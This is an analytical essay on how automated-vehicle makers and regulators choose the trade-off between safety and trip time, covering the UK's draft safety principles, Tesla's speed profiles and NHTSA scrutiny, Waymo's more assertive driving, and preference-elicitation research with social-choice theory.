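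*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) gives every road user a claim to safety. When the car can't satisfy all of these claims, a decision rule set in advance determines which ones yield. The rule might put child pedestrians ahead of passengers, for instance. The framework can accommodate several moral positions, so who bears the risk depends on the rule chosen.

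### How the rules are worded

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which sets a floor, and Britain's roads as a whole should be safer with them than without them. Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

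The draft principles, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set a minimum standard for vehicles equivalent to careful and competent drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, and comparisons with human drivers should use those who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

The standard is worded as a floor, but the department set its level through a trade-off. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines. The department replied that a higher one would have no agreed definition, might go beyond international rules, and would delay deployment and the reduction in road deaths it expects from the vehicles. It describes the chosen level as a balance between road safety and gaining those benefits.

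The draft contains no numerical target. The department expects too little automated driving in Britain in the next few years to show whether a fleet meets one, and crash statistics are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and responding to emergency services. This makes the standard testable before deployment, but nobody can calculate the trade-off it implies between safety and other goals.

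Several of the principles resemble Koopman's conditions. The sixth is to improve safety for everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase. The European Commission's expert group was stricter in 2020, recommending that no category of road user should face more risk even if total harm falls. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, so a vehicle that falls short on one doesn't automatically fail.

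The consultation was due to run until 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a committee's correspondence, puts the full regulatory framework in late 2027.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same benchmark, the competent and careful human driver, and also requires manufacturers to show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk. If countries adopt it, it should take effect in early 2027. The human-driver benchmark sets a floor on safety, but whether the remaining risk is unreasonable depends on what it would cost to reduce it further.

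## Who chooses the point on the frontier

A minimum safety requirement usually leaves more than one acceptable policy. For example, a limit of 5 near-crashes per 1,000 km still allows the hypothetical policies B, C and E, so someone has to choose among them.

In practice, several groups share this decision. Engineers first determine which policies are available. If they search with a weighted sum, they will never find C, so managers and passengers cannot consider it. The company then picks a default from the policies its engineers found and decides whether customers may change it. Regulators can prohibit some of these policies before or after the vehicle goes on sale. Passengers choose from the remaining policies, if the company lets them.

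### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. The driver can pick a speed profile. In October 2025 Tesla added one called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode* reports that Tesla added a slow profile called Sloth the same month.

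The driver gets most of the benefit of a faster driving profile but shares the risk with everyone nearby. Over 12 miles of highway, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 saves about a minute and a half and gives the car a third more kinetic energy.

Some drivers wrote on social media that the new profile exceeded speed limits, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information. NHTSA also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

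The investigation covers only part of the trade-off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December 2025, defines the alleged defect as running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, using the wrong lane and similar violations at railway crossings. It does not include speeding or mention speed profiles. NHTSA asks for 33 details about each incident, including the software version and the car's mileage, but not the profile the driver had selected. Unless Tesla volunteers that information, NHTSA can't use the incident data to tell whether violations are more common under Mad Max than under Sloth. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla five more weeks, until 23 February, to supply the mileage figures needed to calculate any crash rate.

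Regulators have made Tesla remove a driving style from its cars before. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than 50,000 vehicles to disable a feature that let them roll through junctions without a full stop, after regulators said this broke traffic law.

How a company designs the controls also affects who chooses the trade-off. In a complaint to NHTSA, reposted as vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), one owner says that version 13 of Tesla's software let drivers cap their speed at, say, 10% above the posted limit, and that version 14 removed this option from the Standard profile. This is a single complaint, but the difference it describes matters because a cap lets the driver limit one objective and check the result against the speedometer. With a profile, the driver selects by name a combination of speeds, gaps and lane changes that Tesla has already traded off against one another, without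 being shown the settings.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's passengers do not supervise the car and cannot take over, so the company chooses its driving style. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had deliberately made its cars, long known for their caution, drive more assertively.

A more assertive driving style could be a move along the frontier, accepting more risk for quicker trips, or a move to a better frontier, if improved prediction lets the cars take gaps that used to be too risky.

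Waymo's published crash record can't settle this yet, because it pools every version of the software. By the calculation used earlier to compare two policies, detecting a 20% rise in the injury crash rate would take about 640 million miles in each driving style, more than twice what Waymo has driven in total. Detecting a doubling would take about 35 million miles in each. The record could therefore rule out a doubling of the injury crash rate, but not a modest trade of safety for speed. Waymo's own simulations probably contain a better estimate, but the public has no access to them.

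### Building a utility function for each stakeholder

A company or regulator that wants to justify its choice needs a way to find out what people value. Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2022), in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*, propose a framework that an owner, an insurer or a government could each adapt. Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023) explain it in Spanish in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*.

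It starts with a tree of objectives, which the team drew up from the transport literature and checked with a panel of outside experts.

| Branch | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fuel use, trip time, passenger discomfort | Money, time |
| Safety | Injuries and deaths inside and outside the vehicle, respect for life, damage to the vehicle and to infrastructure, environmental impact | People injured or killed, probability of a casualty, money |
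| Reputation | The manufacturer's reputation, public perceptions | Media coverage |

Each objective at the end of a branch gets a measurable attribute. Where no natural measure exists, the framework allows a constructed scale or a proxy, such as media coverage for reputation.

The stakeholder then picks a utility function and the weights in it. In a related model of lane changes, the group adds up the weighted consequences and applies a constant aversion to risk. If every consequence $x_i$ is written so that lower is better, the usual form is

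$$h = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad u = -e^{\rho h}$$

where ρ sets how strongly the stakeholder dislikes risk. When outcomes are certain, this ranks policies exactly as a weighted sum does. When they are uncertain, it penalises gambles. With ρ = 1, an even chance of a harm of 0 or 2 is as bad as a certain harm of 1.43, although the average harm is only 1. An insurer that fears a few very large claims might want a high ρ, and a taxi company with thousands of identical trips a low one.

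The weights reflect moral positions as well as tastes. For example, giving equal weight to the safety of the car's passengers and of people in other vehicles is an egalitarian choice.

The team tested the framework in simulation with three of the objectives, which were trip time, harm to people inside the vehicle and harm to people outside it. In their example, a regulator requires the average plus two standard deviations to stay below 1.4 injuries and 0.25 deaths over a fixed distance. With a weight of 0.1 on the safety of people inside the vehicle, a trip-time weight of 0.1 met these limits, but every trip-time weight of 0.2 or more broke them.

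The regulator then announces a standard set of weights, and a manufacturer hoping to win customers raises the weight on its passengers to 0.7 at the expense of people outside. The car breaks the limits when simulated with those weights, so Ríos Insua and Naveiro consider it reasonable to hold the manufacturer liable after a crash. The article lists the standard weights as 0.1 for inside safety, 0.1 for outside safety and 0.8 for trip time. These would fail the regulator's test, so the last two figures were presumably swapped.

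The slip shows a weakness of regulating weights. A weight of 0.1 on trip time cannot be interpreted without knowing the units and the simulator, and the same weights might produce quite different driving in another company's software. Limits on injuries and deaths mean the same thing for every company, so a regulator could enforce those directly and let each manufacturer find weights that satisfy them.

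### A choice experiment on moral weights

The framework does not specify where the weights come from. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) estimated some of them from people's choices, because people often find it hard to say how much each thing matters.

Researchers recruited 89 people with posters and announcements on a Dutch university campus and kept the data from 87. Each participant read 24 descriptions of a dilemma and for each one chose one of two actions by the car or no action. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, how far the harmed person was responsible for the danger, how much of their life they had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage.

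The analysis assumes that people usually choose the action with the higher utility, but not always:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}+e^{U_0}}$$

$U$ is the sum of the weights for an action's attributes, and $U_0$ is the utility of no action. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If two actions differ by 1 in utility, we would expect people to pick the one with higher utility about 73% of the time, excluding the few who pick neither.

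Gros and colleagues never asked participants to weigh a serious injury or death against a minor injury or none, because physical harm had overwhelmed every other factor in a pilot study. Instead, their model always picks the action in the lower harm group, and uses the fitted weights only when actions fall in the same group. The researchers therefore set the most important trade-off themselves.

Some of the weights, relative to the mildest level of each attribute, were:

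| Attribute level | Serious injury or death | Minor injury or none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed person not responsible | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Severe breach of traffic law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Only the ratios between weights in the same column are meaningful, because the size of every weight also depends on how consistently people chose. A severe breach of the law counted three times as much as high environmental damage when the harm was serious, but about the same when the harm was minor.

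In the serious scenarios, going from a severe injury to a death lowered utility by 1.15, while a severe breach of the law lowered it by 1.87. Other things being equal, the model therefore gives lawfully killing someone about a two-in-three chance of being chosen over severely injuring them in a severe breach of the law. This is hard to accept, especially as every participant said that physical harm should always count and only 13% said so about legality. The model's fit may explain the result, since 13 pairs of parameters were so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate their effects.

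To test their models' predictions, Gros and colleagues cut each model to about 14 parameters. The reduced models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices not used to fit them, where guessing would get 50%. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well short of the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute this to real moral disagreement. If they are right, more data would make the average more precise without reducing the disagreement.

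The sample and survey format also limit the results. Four in five participants were between 18 and 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car. They answered hypothetical questions based on text, and some said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation.

The experiment in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) had no attribute for travel time, comfort or price, which is its largest gap for choosing a point on a frontier. Before the experiment, 100 people had rated how relevant various attributes were, including delay, and the team kept only five that consistently ranked highest. Those five suit a study of crashes, but they leave out what people give up for safety on an ordinary trip.

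Adding minutes to such an experiment would give the exchange rate directly. Suppose the fitted weights were −0.1 per minute and −0.3 per near-crash per 1,000 km. One extra near-crash per 1,000 km would then count as much as 3 extra minutes, and E would score best among the invented policies. But its utility would be only 0.4 higher than B's, so about 40% of people choosing between the two would still choose B.

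Researchers can study drivers' preferences without hypothetical questions by observing how people drive. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) infers how drivers combine their objectives from recorded traffic. The recordings contain only the action each driver took, not how the driver ranked the alternatives or what the people around the car would have preferred.

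### Experts on an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre

Most trade-offs on the road involve no dilemma about who gets hurt. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about one such case. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is currently empty, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

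If the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h, following the cyclist for 2 km adds 2.4 minutes. Following may also make the cyclist uneasy, but overtaking breaks the law and takes the car into a lane where someone may appear.

The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law, depending on the situation. They weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another with no fixed order. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should be able to break a rule in a limited way when following it would defeat more important values.

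That partial priority order still needs numbers before a planner can use it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) supplies some by writing three stakeholders' reasons as formulas. It uses an exponential curve for acceptability, which can change quickly as a car keeps following.

Experts have also compared whole systems for introducing automated vehicles. For *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljevic, List and colleagues, 2021), 19 specialists weighed 13 harms and 8 benefits. They expected regulated introduction, whether through private owners or commercial fleets, to do less harm than either today's traffic or unregulated deployment. Most of the panel are also co-authors of the paper. Members could hand out any number of points, so the team rescaled each member's points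 to add up to 100, in effect deciding that every member should count equally.

### Three people and one car

A robotaxi might affect two riders and a woman who walks along its route but never rides. One rider would accept trips 15 seconds longer in exchange for one fewer near-crash per 1,000 km, and the other would accept trips 30 seconds longer. The pedestrian gains nothing from shorter trips.

| Person | Ranking of the undominated policies |
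|---|---|
| Rider 1 | A, B, C, E |
| Rider 2 | A, B, C, E |
| Pedestrian | E, C, B, A |

Averaging their weights sounds fair, but there are several ways to do it.

- **Minutes per near-crash.** The riders' figures are 0.25 and 0.5, and the pedestrian's is infinite, because no number of minutes would compensate her. The average is infinite too, and E wins.
- **Near-crashes per minute.** The same preferences become 4, 2 and 0. The average is 2, or half a minute per near-crash, and A wins.
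- **Shares of a total weight of 1.** Safety gets 0.2, 0.33 and 1. The average is 0.51, or about 1.05 minutes per near-crash, and B wins.

The same three people have produced three different policies. B is nobody's first choice, but it may still be a sensible compromise because both riders rank it second. A majority vote picks A, and so do the riders if they decide alone. Under A, the pedestrian faces eight times as many near-crashes as under E.

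The averages differ because they compare people differently. Averaging in minutes assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone, averaging in near-crashes assumes that a near-crash is equally bad for everyone, and averaging the shares gives each person the same total influence.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 limits how a group can choose a point on the frontier by combining its members' rankings. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers X to Y whenever everybody in it does, that its ranking of X and Y depends only on how its members rank those two, and that no one person's preferences always decide the group's.

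Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose one person prefers a safe policy, then a fast one, then a smooth one. A second prefers fast, then smooth, then safe, and a third prefers smooth, then safe, then fast. Two of the three prefer safe to fast, two prefer fast to smooth, and two prefer smooth to safe, so every policy loses to another. This is mainly a risk with three or more objectives. If there are only two, and each person likes points on the frontier less the further they are in either direction from a favourite, the median favourite beats every alternative.

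John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is more encouraging. Suppose that each person and the group as a whole meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for choosing between gambles, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. This is compatible with Arrow's theorem, which covers only methods that use rankings, because Harsanyi's sum also uses how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

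Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights on people, though, and the three averages show how much depends on them. Like a total in dollars, the sum doesn't account for who bears the risk. Anyone who objects to this has to give up one of the theorem's conditions for the group or add a limit, such as a floor on the risk to each person.

A floor protects people who have no say in how the car drives. Pedestrians don't buy the car, select its profile or rate the ride, and surveying them street by street is impractical. The same argument supports limiting the range of weights a passenger may choose. Within that range, a passenger can fairly decide between comfort and speed, since they feel most of the consequences.

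Knox and colleagues add that the right function probably varies by region, because values and driving culture differ. They found no research on measuring how well a function serves the people it affects.

### What publishing the frontier would add

At present, outsiders can see at most one point, which is how the company's cars drive. A published frontier would also show the options the company rejected. If a robotaxi operator chose B, residents could see that E would add 8 minutes per trip and debate whether that was too much. Without the chart, they can only argue that the cars should be safer, and the company can respond with a general assurance that safety is its priority.

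Charting trip time against risk would also help separate faults, meaning dominated policies, from choices that people dislike. Tesla's chart would show each profile from Sloth to Mad Max, and Waymo's would show its software before and after it became more assertive.

Companies could raise several objections:

- **Trade secrets.** Competitors could learn how good a company's planner is. A regulator can deal with much of this. When NHTSA requests data, a company can ask it to keep business information confidential by sending a complete version along with a redacted one for the public.
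- **Liability.** The chart would prove that the company knew of a safer policy and rejected it. But every car could be driven more slowly, so a safer policy always exists. A court would need to ask whether the company gave up too much safety, and the frontier is the right evidence for that.
- **Penalising the diligent.** A company that searches hard finds more safe alternatives and so appears to have rejected more. One that tests a single setting has nothing embarrassing to publish. A regulator could avoid this by requiring everyone to run the same settings on the same routes.
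- **Misleading charts.** Simulated near-crashes are not injuries, and a company could pick the measures that flatter its cars. This is a good reason to have someone else pick them.

Crash data from the road would not fix the last problem by itself. A letter from mid-2026, published by Senator Markey's office, criticises Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving as self-selected, because the company reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes. If data from the worst crashes is the most likely to be missing, and faster driving causes more of these crashes, the figures would overstate Mad Max's safety the most.

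Even complete data would not separate the effect of a profile from differences between the drivers who choose it. Drivers who select Mad Max may be younger, more impatient or more often on empty highways than those who select Sloth, so a higher crash rate would not show that the profile caused it. Running every profile through the same simulated traffic removes those differences, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. Publishing both the real-world data and the simulation results would let others check one against the other.
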